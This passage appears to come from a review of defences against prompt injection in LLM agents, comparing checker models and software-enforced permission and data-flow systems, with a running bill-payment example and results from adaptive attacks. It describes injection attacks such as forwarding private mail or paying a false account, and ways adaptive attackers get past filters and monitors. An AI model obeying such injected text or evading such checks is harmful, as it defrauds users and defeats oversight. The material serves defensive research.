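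The extra model calls slow agents down. He, Zhu and colleagues timed agents on AgentDojo under attack. With AttriGuard, the average run went from 11.5 to 32.4 seconds on Gemini 2.5 Flash and from 14.2 to 41.2 seconds on Llama. MELON took 16.6 and 29.5 seconds, but some of its runs were short because it had stopped them. On AgentPI, Task Shield was even slower than MELON. Jia and colleagues report no timings of their own, and Lin and colleagues acknowledge that VIGIL's search for alternatives can add significant overhead on complex tasks.

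### The bill under a goal check and a masked rerun

Suppose the user writes "pay the bill in the latest email", and the email contains the forwarding attack. Task Shield would list two goals, finding the latest email and paying the bill in it. Fetching the email serves both. The checker then extracts two instructions from the email. It scores paying the bill at 1 and forwarding the user's private mail at 0, and warns the agent about the forwarding. If the agent tries to forward the mail anyway, the checker scores that tool call at 0 too, and the software blocks it, but the agent still pays the bill.

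MELON would also protect the private mail, but it probably wouldn't pay the bill. The masked run follows any instructions it finds, including the bill's request for payment. When the agent proposes the payment, it matches a stored call and the run stops, even if the bill is honest. Zhu and colleagues report a case from AgentDojo in which the user asked the agent to pay a bill stored in a file, the file contained a request for a bank transfer, and MELON raised an alarm. It was one of nine false alarms in 97 clean tasks. Zhu and colleagues argue that all nine were real security risks, because the users had told the agent to follow unverified instructions. Their argument is reasonable for a to-do list on a public web page, but a payment assistant needs to be able to pay bills.

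Task Shield doesn't stop the false-account attack. The payment serves the user's goal, and comparing the call's parameters with the request doesn't expose the false account, because the request doesn't mention an account. The checker's prompt includes a warning that information from tools may be untrustworthy, but Task Shield allows any call that scores above 0.

MELON might stop the fraudulent payment, but only for the same reason it stops genuine ones. If the email just lists an amount and an account number, the masked run has no instruction to follow, so MELON lets both kinds of payment through.

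The newer methods don't solve this. AttriGuard's rewriting keeps the account number as a fact, so the second run would probably propose the same payment. He, Zhu and colleagues exclude cases where the user lets outside content fully determine an action or a critical parameter, which is partly why they removed 62 of AgentDojo's 944 attack cases. VIGIL takes its constraints from the user's request, which contains no account number to check against.

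### The checker is also a model

The main objection to these methods is that an attacker may be able to mislead the checker as well as the agent. Task Shield's checker reads tool results to extract instructions, and reads much of the conversation when it scores a tool call. Jia and colleagues used the same model as agent and checker, and acknowledge that adaptive attacks are a weakness. Wang and colleagues object that LLM-based defences don't explain their decisions reliably, which would apply to the reasons Task Shield's checker writes for its scores.

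Even a checker that follows its own instructions perfectly may struggle to recognise an attack, because outside text often does determine what a task requires. In *CARI*, Fu, Wu and colleagues (2026) gave coding agents the same malicious text in three places. GPT-5.4-mini carried out the attacker's action in 9% of runs when the text was in a debugging file, 36% when it was in a log, and 93% when it came back as an error message after the agent acted. Programmers normally use error messages to decide what to fix, so an action based on one looks like part of the job. The experiment tested agents, not checkers, but a checker that judges whether an action serves the task also has to distinguish legitimate work from actions prompted by an attacker.

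Zhu and colleagues avoid asking a model for a verdict. MELON's masked run is free to obey the injection, and simple arithmetic compares the calls. They also offer a guarantee for a version with n masked runs, each with a different neutral request. If μ is the expected similarity between a malicious call and the masked runs' calls, and θ is the alarm threshold, the chance of missing the attack is at most

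exp(−2n(μ − θ)²)

With μ = 0.7, θ = 0.5 and n = 100, the formula gives about 0.03%. But this would require 100 extra runs at every step, and the formula treats the runs' errors as independent even though the same model reads the same text each time. The guarantee also requires μ to be greater than θ, which nobody can ensure for an attack designed against MELON.

He, Zhu and colleagues reject self-explanation because a hijacked agent can invent a justification. AttriGuard's final judge receives only the user's request and the tool calls, so an attacker can't address it directly in an email, though a call's parameters may contain the attacker's words. The model that rewrites the tool results does read the attacker's text. Still, comparing AttriGuard's two runs explains a decision better than a written reason would, because a person can see which call disappeared. Lin and colleagues protect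 VIGIL's constraints by fixing them before any outside text arrives, and they divide the verifier's decision into two narrower ones. Without VIGIL's verifier, the success rate of attacks through tools rose from 8% to 45%.

The best evidence on these replies comes from He, Zhu and colleagues, who ran an adaptive attack on 61 AgentDojo cases with Gemini 2.5 Flash, allowing up to 200 attempts per case. The attack succeeded in 50 cases against MELON, 18 against PromptArmor and four against AttriGuard. AttriGuard is their own method, and they tested it in a stricter setting than the one used for its utility figures. In a separate test on GPT-4.1-mini, the stricter setting lowered benign utility by about three points.

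## The case for enforcing permissions and data flow outside the model

A model used as a checker can stop most attacks, but an attacker may find wording that misleads it. Supporters of enforcement outside the model would instead have ordinary software with fixed rules decide which tool calls to execute. The model still reads an email and proposes the calls, but the software applies its rules however the email is worded.

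*Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues, 2025) points out that a model that correctly refuses 99% of unauthorised actions leaves 1% for attackers to exploit. If each attempt had an independent 1% chance of success, an attacker with 100 attempts would have a 63% chance of getting through at least once. A rule enforced outside the model, such as one that blocks payments to unlisted accounts, applies in the same way to every attempt.

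*Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026) cites SQL injection as a precedent. Programmers solved that problem with parameterised queries rather than by getting better at recognising malicious text. These queries fix the structure of a database command before adding the user's text, so the text can't become part of the command. Natural language has no grammar that separates commands from data, so the same fix can't work inside an LLM. But a tool call has a fixed structure, consisting of a tool name and a set of parameters, that software can check reliably.

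Since the 1970s, security engineers have called the program that does the checking a reference monitor. Every action must pass through it, attackers must not be able to tamper with it, and it should be small enough for people to verify.

### Progent: rules for tool calls

Progent, which Shi, He and colleagues (2025) describe in *Progent*, gives the agent a list of rules. Each rule names a tool, allows or forbids its use, and can set conditions on the parameters. For an electricity bill of 120 euros, a policy in simplified notation might be:

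```
allow read_emails  when count = 1
allow send_money   when recipient = "ELEC-4471" and amount <= 120
```

When the agent proposes a call, the software looks up the rules for that tool and applies any "forbid" rules before the "allow" rules. If no rule matches, it blocks the call. This policy has no rule for sending mail, so the forwarding attack fails even if the attacker fully controls the agent. The agent receives an error message explaining the block and can then pay the bill.

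However, nobody can write the second rule before reading the email, because the user's request doesn't mention an account or an amount. Progent therefore has an LLM write a first policy from the user's request and the list of tools, and revise it as the agent learns more. After each tool call, the LLM decides, without seeing what the tool returned, whether the policy might need revising. It reads the result only if it decides to revise the policy.

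An attacker's text could still influence the revision, so Progent compares the new policy with the old one. Let A(P) be the set of tool calls that policy P allows. If

A(P′) ⊆ A(P)

then the new policy P′ allows nothing that P didn't, and it takes effect automatically. Any other revision is an expansion and requires approval. The comparison is the job of an SMT solver, a program that works out whether a set of logical conditions can all hold at once. It looks for a tool call that P′ would allow and P would block.

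Lowering the payment limit from 120 to 100 euros narrows the policy, but replacing the electricity company's account number with another one expands it, even though the policy still allows payments to only one account. Expansions need approval, so between approvals the set of permitted calls can shrink but never grow, which Shi and colleagues call monotonic confinement. The operator can have a person review each expansion, set approval rules for particular tools, or have the software accept or reject all expansions.

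### FIDES and RTBAS: labels for trust and secrecy

Progent's rules check the values in a tool call but don't record where those values came from. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025), a paper from Microsoft, describes FIDES, which does this by attaching two labels to each piece of data. One marks the data as trusted (T) or untrusted (U), and the other marks it as public (L, for low secrecy) or secret (H, for high).

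When the system combines data, the result gets the more restrictive label of each kind. With ⊔ as the symbol for combining labels,

T ⊔ T = T, T ⊔ U = U, L ⊔ L = L, L ⊔ H = H

and when the agent calls a tool,

label of the result = label of the call ⊔ labels of the parameters ⊔ labels of the data the tool reads

A trusted call with one untrusted parameter produces an untrusted result. FIDES applies the same caution to the model, giving each answer the combined label of everything the model read, because nobody can tell exactly which parts of the input shaped the answer.

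The secrecy label can also be a list of people who may read the data. If the user and the electricity company may read one email, and the user and a doctor may read another, only the user may read a summary of both.

Before each tool call, the software checks the labels against a policy. Costa and colleagues give two basic policies:

- The agent may take a consequential action, such as a payment, only if the call and its parameters are trusted.
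- The agent may send data to someone only if that person is allowed to read it.

On their own, these policies would severely limit most agents. Once an agent read one untrusted email, all its later actions would count as untrusted, and the software would block every payment. FIDES avoids this by hiding untrusted data from the agent's main model. The model sees a variable name such as #email.body# instead of the email's text, and can pass the variable to another tool without reading its contents. If it needs something from the text, it can send a question to a second, quarantined model that has no tools. The answer goes into a new variable, which is also untrusted. Simon Willison, a software developer, proposed splitting the work between two models this way in 2023 and called it the Dual LLM pattern.

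The main model sometimes needs information from the text to choose the next step. Suppose the user wants a calendar entry if any recent email contains a meeting request. FIDES can restrict the quarantined model's answer to yes or no and record the restriction in the label. A policy may then let the agent act on the answer, because one bit is too little to carry an instruction. An attacker can still change the answer from no to yes, but can't use it to introduce a new task.

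*RTBAS* (Zhong, Chen and colleagues, 2025) handles the spread of restrictive labels differently. Before each step, a screener identifies which parts of the agent's history matter for the next call. The software hides the rest, and the call gets only the labels of what remains visible. If those labels still violate the policy, RTBAS prompts the user to confirm the call.

This arrangement limits the harm a bad screener can do. If the screener discards a passage by mistake, the agent may fail at the task, but the passage can't influence the call because the agent no longer sees it. The screener is either an LLM or a small neural network that uses attention scores, which are measured with a small open model even when the agent runs on a closed one. Scores below 0.2 (on a scale from 0 to 1) made up 74% to 86% of the distribution for irrelevant data. But for agents built on Claude, they also made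 up 44% of the distribution for relevant data, so a simple cut-off at 0.2 would often hide something the agent needed.

### CaMeL: planning before reading

CaMeL, a 2025 system from a team that included two of AgentDojo's developers, makes the plan before any model has read outside text. A planning model receives only the user's request and writes a short program. For the bill, the program might look like this:

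```
email = get_latest_email()
bill  = ask_quarantined_model(email, "amount and account number")
send_money(bill.account, bill.amount)
```

An interpreter, which is ordinary software, then runs the program line by line. The quarantined model reads the email but has no tools. According to Narisetty and colleagues, each value has a tag recording its origin and who may read it, and the interpreter checks these tags whenever the program calls a tool. The account number, for instance, stays tagged as coming from the email.

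*Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026) groups CaMeL with FIDES because both keep untrusted data out of the planning model's context. In FIDES, the main model chooses one step at a time and may decide to look inside a variable, though doing so adds an untrusted label. CaMeL instead writes its program before the first tool call. Christodorescu and colleagues see this as an advantage because developers can use standard code analysis to check whether the program matches the user's goal.

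### The bill under all three systems

All three systems stop the forwarding attack, but at different points. With Progent, the agent reads the attacker's instruction and may try to follow it, but no rule allows it to send mail. With FIDES, the instruction sits in a variable, and the main model doesn't see it unless it opens the variable. If it does, its context becomes untrusted, and the software blocks payment of the bill as well as any message to someone who isn't allowed to read the mail. With CaMeL, the program has no line that sends mail, and nothing in the email can add one.

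The false-account attack is harder to stop. Progent's LLM might start with a policy that allows payments to any account, since the user asked for a payment without naming a recipient. After reading the email, it would restrict payments to the account number given there, which is the attacker's. That counts as a narrowing, so it takes effect without approval. If the first policy allows no payments, adding the attacker's account is an expansion, and a person may see the number before any money is sent. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that Progent can't defend against attacks that stay within the permissions the task requires.

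FIDES could stop the payment, because the account number carries an untrusted label. But in their tests, Costa and colleagues used a looser policy for payments that checks the label of the call and ignores the labels of its parameters. The call is trusted because it resulted from the user's request alone, so the money goes to the attacker. The stricter policy, which also checks the parameters' labels, would block the fraudulent payment, but it would also block payment of every genuine bill that arrives by ordinary email.

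With CaMeL, the program pays the attacker if the payment policy accepts account numbers from emails. If the policy accepts only numbers the user supplied, it blocks both bills.

A better policy would use information from outside the email. Progent's rules can test whether a value is on a list, so one of them could allow payments only to accounts that the user has paid before:

```
allow send_money when recipient in saved_payees
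```

The electricity company's bill would then go through at once, but a payment to the attacker's account would not. The software could ask the user about a first bill from a new company. FIDES could restrict the quarantined model's answer to the same list, so that an attacker could at worst send money to the wrong regular payee. The list is the kind of extra evidence that Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian's argument calls for. A text filter or a trained model has it only if someone supplies it, and a model might ignore it even then.

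### Security, utility and token cost

Shi and colleagues tested Progent on AgentDojo with GPT-4o as both the agent and the policy writer. To imitate a careless user, they had the software approve every expansion of permissions. Attack success fell from 39.9% to 1.0%, and they report that Progent preserved utility both with and without attacks. On Agent Security Bench, attack success fell from 70.3% to 3.9%. Most of the attacks that still succeeded used tools with names and descriptions very similar to those of legitimate tools.

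Progent's first policy provided most of the protection on AgentDojo. Attack success was 2.5% with revisions switched off. It fell to 0% when a person reviewed the first policy and every expansion, but Shi and colleagues assumed that this person would never allow payments without restricting the recipient and would reject any attempt to add a malicious address. The 0% was therefore achieved with an assumed perfect reviewer, whereas a real one would have to recognise a false account number.

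Only 6% of revisions were expansions, so a reviewer would have had little to do. But Shi and colleagues had allowed all harmless read-only tools in advance, which probably reduced the number of requests. Utility may be harder to preserve in other settings. On AgentPI, where tasks depend more on outside content, Progent's benign utility fell below 30%.

FIDES has equally good security results. Costa and colleagues tested it with GPT-4o against AgentDojo's strongest standard attack, which succeeded 152 times against an ordinary agent. Against FIDES without policy checks, the attack succeeded 21 times, because the main model sometimes read a variable's contents and followed instructions in them. With policy checks, it never succeeded. All these counts were corrected after inspection, and AgentDojo had originally recorded three successes against the full system. Costa and colleagues excluded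 attacks that AgentDojo had scored wrongly, but also actions that their policies permit, such as posting a Slack message without links, and attacks that change only the wording of an answer. The zero therefore means only that no attack violated the policies.

The cost in utility was large. The table gives the share of clean tasks completed, with a simple average over the four worlds.

| GPT-4o agent | Workspace | Travel | Banking | Slack | Average |
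|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary agent, no policy checks | 75.0% | 70.0% | 98.8% | 93.3% | 84% |
| Ordinary agent with policy checks | 37.0% | 73.0% | 37.5% | 20.0% | 42% |
| FIDES with policy checks | 59.0% | 41.0% | 52.5% | 47.6% | 50% |

In the paper's introduction, Costa and colleagues highlight that FIDES completes 8% more tasks than a basic planner. That planner is the ordinary agent in the second row, which already completed far fewer tasks because of the policies. FIDES's completion rate was 34 percentage points lower than an undefended agent's. FIDES did better with OpenAI's reasoning model o1, completing 61% of tasks on average, but an undefended o1 agent completed 84%. The introduction also mentions a loss of only 6.3%, but this is for o1 with the policy checks switched off, which removes FIDES's guarantees.

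Some tasks failed because FIDES is meant to block them. Many banking tasks tell the agent to read a file and follow its instructions, but FIDES then stops it from moving money. Costa and colleagues classify 44% of the banking tasks and 43% of the Slack tasks as requiring the agent to choose its actions based on what it reads, compared with 5% in Workspace. Other tasks failed because GPT-4o mixed up variable names or fetched untrusted data that it didn't need. The improvement with o1 suggests that a more capable model should make fewer of these mistakes.

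CaMeL appears to lose much less. Narisetty and colleagues, who take their figures from the CaMeL paper, report that an agent using OpenAI's o3 completed 77% of AgentDojo tasks with CaMeL and 84% without it. They list these as results under attack, and say that none of the injections CaMeL is designed to stop succeeded. This doesn't prove that CaMeL is a better design than FIDES, because o3 is newer than o1 and the policies differed. CaMeL also needs a model that writes good programs, which may be why it did badly with the small models in the CapLite study.

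CaMeL used 2.82 times as many input tokens and 2.73 times as many output tokens as the undefended agent. At those ratios, an average run in the AgentPI experiment would go from about 4,500 input tokens to 12,700, and from about 470 output tokens to 1,270. The FIDES and Progent papers give no token figures. Costa and colleagues did not optimise FIDES for efficiency and acknowledge that each question to the quarantined model adds a step. Progent's overhead comes from writing and revising policies, and it was small on AgentPI.

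Zhong and colleagues report that RTBAS prevented every AgentDojo attack that violated their policies and reduced utility under attack by about 2%. FIDES lost much more utility, but it has to block some calls that RTBAS can ask the user to approve.

The systems also differ in how much engineering they require. Progent can run as a separate program between an existing agent and its tools. Narisetty and colleagues judge that CaMeL requires developers to rewrite the agent and that FIDES requires them to replace its planner. All three work with closed models. *AgentDyn* has since tested Progent and CaMeL on harder tasks than AgentDojo's. Progent held up in a small adaptive test by Narisetty and colleagues.

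### What the guarantees cover

Each of these systems is proven to have only specific security properties, though supporters often describe them as provably secure. Progent guarantees that the agent makes no tool call outside the current policy, and that the policy never expands without approval. It doesn't guarantee that the policy is right, and it does nothing about attacks on the agent's written answers, such as a false statement in a summary.

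Costa and colleagues prove that FIDES can enforce a property called explicit secrecy. Consider a fixed sequence of steps, and let g(d) be the state of the data after the agent has taken those steps from starting data d. The sequence satisfies explicit secrecy if

d₁ and d₂ have the same public data ⇒ g(d₁) and g(d₂) have the same public data

Changing the secrets can't change anything an outsider can see, as long as the agent takes the same steps.

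But secrets can also influence which steps the agent takes. For example, an assistant might check the user's bank balance and, if there isn't enough money for the electricity bill, write to the company to ask for more time. The company could then guess that the balance is low, even if the message doesn't mention it. Explicit secrecy permits this. A stronger property, non-interference, would rule it out, but Costa and colleagues consider it impractical because an agent that had read anything secret could then hardly use a tool with publicly visible effects. Their proof also leaves out side channels such as message timing and network packet size. CaMeL's developers demonstrated a similar weakness in their own system.

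The guarantee for actions is also limited. FIDES can ensure that untrusted text doesn't determine which consequential tool the agent calls, but the quarantined model may still misread the email or follow an injection in it. It could then return an empty summary or the wrong account number. A policy that requires trusted parameters would keep the wrong number from reaching the payment tool, but with the loss of utility already described.

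All of this depends on correct labels. Costa and colleagues marked a data field as untrusted if at least one AgentDojo attack used it. This gave them a clear baseline, but it relied on knowing where the attacks would be. A company that deploys FIDES must decide in advance which of its emails, files and databases a stranger could have written to, and one mistake may be enough to let an attack through. Narisetty and colleagues warn that the deployed form of FIDES treats data as trusted if someone forgets to label it. The user's request also counts as trusted, so the guarantee fails if someone tricks the user into pasting an attacker's text into it.

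Every tool call must also pass through the software. When Progent runs as a separate program, it can't control any built-in agent tools that bypass it. Developers can fix this by adding Progent to the agent's own code.

Although these conditions are demanding, people can check them. An auditor can read a list of 20 rules or trace where a database gets its entries, but nobody can inspect a trained model's weights in the same way to find out whether the model will obey the next injection.

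### Who writes the policy

The developer of a phone app requests permissions once, because the app always does the same job. Christodorescu and colleagues observe that an agent has no developer to do this. If a user tells the agent to comment on issue 745 in a software project, it should be allowed only to open that page and write in the comment box. If the user then asks for a summary of the issue, the agent needs different permissions, and by then it may have read untrusted text. Restarting the agent with an empty context would be safe, but it would forget what it had learned.

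Costa and colleagues avoid the problem by writing policies for tools instead of tasks. They wrote three general policies and assigned one to each of 27 tools. Payments, password changes and hotel bookings, for example, all require a trusted call. An organisation could do this once and have its security staff review the result. But a tool's rule then applies to every request that uses it, however harmless, which is partly why FIDES blocks so many legitimate tasks.

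Having a model write a policy for each task, as Progent does, makes the rules fit more closely and saves the user from writing them. It also brings back some of the uncertainty that enforcement outside the model is meant to remove, because the model may write a bad policy and the software will still enforce it. Progent's first policy is relatively safe because the model writes it before reading any outside text, but it can still be too broad if the request is vague. In Shi and colleagues' tests, attack success stayed below 5% with every model they tried as the policy writer. The small models in the CapLite study did much worse.

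Revisions are riskier because the model writes them after reading text that an attacker may control. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) warns that Progent's revisions may loosen the rules by accident, but it appears to describe a version without the solver check. With that check, the rules can loosen only with approval, so the security of an expansion depends on the approver. An operator who has the software approve everything gives up monotonic confinement in practice, even though the solver still identifies every expansion correctly.

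A policy's decisions are easier to explain than a model's, whoever writes the policy. If Progent blocks a payment, the log can show the rule, the account number in the call and the condition that the number failed. With FIDES or CaMeL, the log can also show that the number came from an email. Anyone can repeat the check and get the same answer.

However, the explanation covers only the last step. The user learns which rule blocked the payment, but if a model wrote the rule, nobody may know why it chose a limit of 120 euros or left out a legitimate payee. Labels can also be uninformative. "The agent had read an untrusted email" fully and accurately explains why FIDES blocked a payment, but the explanation would be the same whether the bill was fraudulent or genuine.

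## Whether measured security survives an attacker who adapts

Developers usually test a defence with static attacks, written before the defence existed. On AgentDojo the standard choice is a direct instruction in a fixed format. A filter can stop it every time by learning to recognise the format, but an attacker who sees the instruction fail can write a different one. Narisetty and colleagues argue that such tests measure resistance to a known set of attacks, and that readers mistake this for resistance to attackers.

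Researchers made the same mistake with image classifiers. Ma and colleagues recount that many defences against doctored images did well on fixed attacks but failed once someone adapted the attack to them. In 2020, Tramèr and colleagues broke thirteen defences whose developers had already tried adaptive attacks of their own. So even a developer's own adaptive test, though better than a static one, can be too weak.

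### Knowledge and attempts

An attacker can adapt by learning about the defence or by trying repeatedly, and can do either without the other. Someone who knows that a company uses PIGuard can write a single email designed to get past it, while an attacker with no knowledge of the company's defences can send fifty different emails and keep whatever works.

Attackers who can rent or download the same model and defence can practise on them in private, so "one attempt" in a table of results can mean one email sent after thousands of practice attempts.

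Knowledge isn't always an advantage. An injection has to get past the defence and then persuade the agent, so

P(success) = P(gets past the defence) × P(agent obeys, given that it got past)

Rewording an injection to pass a filter can lower the attack's overall success rate if it makes the agent less likely to obey. Suppose a blunt order passes the filter 10% of the time and the agent then obeys it 60% of the time, for a success rate of 6%. A gentler version might pass the filter 50% of the time but persuade the agent only 10% of the time, for a success rate of 5%. Ma and colleagues saw a similar effect when they gave their automated attacker PIGuard's internal scores and the reason for each failure. The attacker's success rate fell from 28.0% to 23.4% because it concentrated on passing the filter and wrote injections that the agent ignored.

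### Twelve defences under strong attack

In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, including researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, attacked 12 published defences. Some were designed to stop jailbreaks, and others, including spotlighting, sandwiching, StruQ and Meta-SecAlign, were designed to stop prompt injection. The attacker knew the defence and had many attempts and plenty of computing power.

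All the attacks repeat the same loop of proposing injections, scoring them, keeping the best and revising them. Nasr and colleagues ran this loop in four ways. They used the model's weights to calculate which changes to the text would help, trained an LLM to write attacks, ran a genetic search, and held an online contest with more than 500 human participants.

Most of the defences had an attack success rate above 90%, although the developers of most had reported rates near zero. AgentDojo's static attacks succeeded as little as 1% of the time against spotlighting and sandwiching, while genetic search succeeded more than 95% of the time against both. The human contestants found 265 successful attacks on spotlighting and 178 on sandwiching.

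These rates aren't comparable across defences, because Nasr and colleagues chose the attack they expected to work best against each one and the benchmarks differed. They also deliberately ignored the cost of an attack, arguing that a defence shouldn't count as secure if a cluster of graphics processors can break it in a day. That is the right standard for an agent that controls a company's bank account. Cost matters more for an assistant that pays household bills, since nobody would spend hundreds of euros on computing to redirect a payment of €120 unless the same injection worked on thousands of users.

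None of the twelve defences tested in this study enforces permissions or data flow in software outside the model, so the results are not direct evidence about Progent, FIDES or CaMeL. Ma and colleagues say the study tested no system-level defence, but it tested StruQ, which they themselves classify as system-level.

### Training an attacker

*PISmith* (Yin, Geng and colleagues, 2026) trained a small LLM to write injections, with access only to the defended model's answers. In each of ten passes through 100 training examples, the attacker writes 15 injections per example, for a total of 15,000 queries. The reward is 1 for each injection that succeeds and 0 for each that fails. He and colleagues compared this attacker with one other while developing PIPETTE.

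Against a good defence, nearly every injection gets a reward of 0. The attacker then copies its few lucky successes until its injections are almost identical, and it stops finding new ones. Yin and colleagues therefore reward variety while successes are rare, and give each success extra weight.

These two changes made the attack much more effective against Meta-SecAlign. With the same number of queries, ordinary reinforcement learning succeeded at the first attempt in 5% of cases and PISmith in 87%, averaged over 13 benchmarks covering question answering, document search and long texts. If Yin and colleagues had tested only ordinary reinforcement learning, Meta-SecAlign would have looked secure against an adaptive attacker.

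They then attacked seven text-level defences on the same benchmarks, with Qwen3-4B as the protected model. One of these defences, DataSentinel, is a detector trained to withstand adaptive attacks.

| Defence | Utility without attacks | Success of a fixed attack | PISmith, first attempt | PISmith, within ten attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74% | 85% | 92% | 100% |
| Sandwiching | 74% | 76% | 91% | 99% |
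| Warning in the prompt | 73% | 83% | 92% | 99% |
| PromptArmor | 74% | 58% | 92% | 100% |
| PIGuard | 72% | 22% | 82% | 92% |
| PromptGuard | 66% | 25% | 89% | 96% |
| DataFilter | 63% | 22% | 49% | 71% |
| DataSentinel | 55% | 12% | 52% | 63% |

No defence combined high utility with low attack success. DataFilter and DataSentinel hindered the attacker most, but they also reduced utility the most, and the attacker's first attempt still succeeded about half the time.

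Yin and colleagues' test was difficult for the defences partly for reasons unrelated to adaptation. PromptArmor missed more than half of the static attacks in this test, though it stopped all of them when Shi and colleagues tested it on AgentDojo. The model was small, and the attacker only had to change a written answer, for example by adding a phishing link or a false error message. Yin and colleagues did not test any execution-level defence.

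Attacking an agent is harder, because the attacker has to make the agent call the right tool with the right parameters. On AgentDojo, static attacks succeeded at most 2% of the time against GPT-5-nano, a model that OpenAI had equipped to resist injections. PISmith, a trained attacker, succeeded 24% of the time on the first attempt and 38% within ten. These rates rose to 52% and 75% when Yin and colleagues trained the attacker on a wider range of tasks, which shows that much of the model's apparent resistance had come from the attacker's narrow training.

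### Ten defences and six rounds

Ma and colleagues gave their attacker far fewer attempts. In AutoDojo, the attacker isn't told which defence the agent has and sees only how often an injection succeeds. An LLM looks at the best injections so far, guesses why they worked or failed, and writes a new one. AutoDojo then tries it on every user task in which the agent reads the same piece of text. After six rounds, it keeps the best new injection.

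Ma and colleagues tested ten defences with five models on 389 cases from AgentDojo's banking, Slack and travel environments. The table gives attack success rates for GPT-4o-mini. ProtectAI is another small classifier. DRIFT plans the agent's tool calls in advance and has an LLM check any departures from the plan. ROPE blocks a call if a sensitive parameter came from untrusted content.

| Defence | Static attack | AutoDojo |
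|---|---|---|
| None | 58.6% | 52.4% |
| Reminder before each tool result | 39.3% | 40.4% |
| Spotlighting (delimiters) | 51.7% | 46.8% |
| PromptGuard | 54.2% | 49.4% |
| PIGuard | 0.0% | 28.0% |
| ProtectAI | 7.2% | 15.4% |
| DataFilter | 12.6% | 33.4% |
| Progent | 8.2% | 7.7% |
| DRIFT | 2.6% | 6.4% |
| ROPE | 6.4% | 4.4% |
| CaMeL | 0.0% | 0.0% |

In some rows the adaptive attack did worse than the static one, because Ma and colleagues did not allow AutoDojo to fall back on an existing injection. A real attacker could use whichever worked better, so the higher figure in each row is more realistic.

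One of the banking runs shows how PIGuard failed. The user asked the agent to pay a bill stored in a file. PIGuard removed the static injection, which was an obvious order. AutoDojo's injection looked like part of the bill and contained no sentence that read as an order, so PIGuard let it through and the agent paid the attacker. The search had produced an injection similar to the false-account attack.

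The 28.0% attack success rate with GPT-4o-mini is also PIGuard's worst result across the five models. With the other four, the rate ranged from 0.8% for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 10.5% for DeepSeek-v4-Flash. An undefended Haiku agent had an attack success rate of only 1.8% under AutoDojo, so switching from GPT-4o-mini to Haiku would have improved security more than adding PIGuard to GPT-4o-mini.

The attack success rate against Progent stayed low, rising from 1.5% to 3.6% on Gemini 2.5 Flash and from 2.8% to 4.6% on DeepSeek-v4-Flash. But Progent faced a slightly easier test than the filters, because Ma and colleagues saved money by developing the attacks on Progent and DRIFT with a cheaper policy-writing model than the one in the final test. They acknowledge that an attacker who practised on the real configuration could do better. Ma also led the development of ROPE, so its good result needs independent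 confirmation.

Ma and colleagues then sorted the user tasks by how much each leaves for outside content to determine. In a fully specified request, the user gives the action and all its details, such as the new address to put on file. A request to pay the bill in the latest email leaves the parameters open, because the agent has to look up the amount and the account. A request to do everything on a web page's to-do list also leaves the actions open.

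| Defence (GPT-4o-mini, AutoDojo) | Action open | Parameters open | Fully specified |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 79.2% | 60.5% | 32.3% |
| DataFilter | 54.2% | 38.2% | 20.5% |
| PIGuard | 54.2% | 31.1% | 17.3% |
| ProtectAI | 45.8% | 18.5% | 3.9% |
| Progent | 8.3% | 10.1% | 3.1% |
| DRIFT | 4.2% | 8.0% | 3.9% |

The filters offered the least protection on tasks where the agent depended most on what it read. When the user has told the agent to follow instructions on a web page, an attacker can add to the instructions there without writing anything suspicious. Progent and DRIFT don't follow this pattern. Ma and colleagues explain that on many action-open tasks these defences permit only tools that read data, a restriction that must also stop the agent from doing some of what the user wanted.

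The first column is based on only four user tasks and 24 attack cases, so PIGuard's 54.2% corresponds to 13 successful attacks. AgentDyn has 12 tasks of this kind. The same pattern appeared in its coding and shopping worlds but not in its everyday errands world, where attacks on an undefended GPT-4o-mini agent succeeded more than 66% of the time for every type of task.

### A small independent test of Progent

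Narisetty and colleagues tested Progent with Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model that served as both the agent and the policy writer. They used eight user tasks from each of three AgentDojo worlds. Their adaptive attack was a single hand-written template, designed to get the model that revises Progent's policy to accept the attacker's action as legitimate. They knew how the defence worked but did not refine the attack after seeing it fail.

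| World | Attack success, no defence | Progent, static attack | Progent, adaptive attack | Utility under attack, no defence | Utility under attack, Progent (static attack) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Banking | 19.0% | 1.9% | 3.7% | 31.9% | 31.9% |
| Slack | 58.3% | 10.8% | 4.2% | 47.5% | 20.8% |
| Workspace | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 56.3% | 28.5% |
| Average | 25.8% | 4.2% | 2.6% | 45.2% | 27.1% |

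Progent stopped most of the static attacks, and the adaptive template succeeded even less often on average. Either a strong defence or a weak attack could explain this result. Narisetty and colleagues suspect that making the injection sound harmless to the policy writer also made it less persuasive to the agent. Ma and colleagues' attacker had the same problem when it had access to PIGuard's scores.

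The averages include Workspace, where no attack succeeded even without a defence. Across the other two worlds, the attack success rates average 38.7%, 6.4% and 4.0%. Slack had only 40 attack cases, so the drop from 10.8% to 4.2% there is a difference of two or three cases. Narisetty and colleagues ran everything three times and got nearly the same results, but repeating the same tasks doesn't make up for the small sample.

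In this setting, Progent reduced the share of user tasks the agent completed under attack from 45.2% to 27.1% and required about 15 times as many model calls per task. Narisetty and colleagues work for LaunchSafe, a company that builds its own security tools on the same approach, and their paper has not been peer reviewed. Their attack success rates agree with those reported by Progent's developers, which were roughly 0.5% to 4.2% for adaptive attacks on GPT-4o. The test is modest evidence that one obvious trick fails against Progent, but it can't show how Progent would fare against a long search for a working attack.

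### Success after many attempts

Some AI companies now report how often an attack succeeds within a given number of attempts. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports that attacks on that model succeeded 4.7% of the time within one attempt, 33.6% within ten and 63% within a hundred. It attributes these rates to a benchmark by the security firm Gray Swan, but VentureBeat and Narisetty et al. say they come from coding environments, so it isn't clear what the agent was doing.

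If each attempt had the same independent chance p of success, the chance of at least one success in n attempts would be

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

With p = 4.7%, this gives 38% for ten attempts and 99% for a hundred. The actual rates are lower, especially at a hundred.

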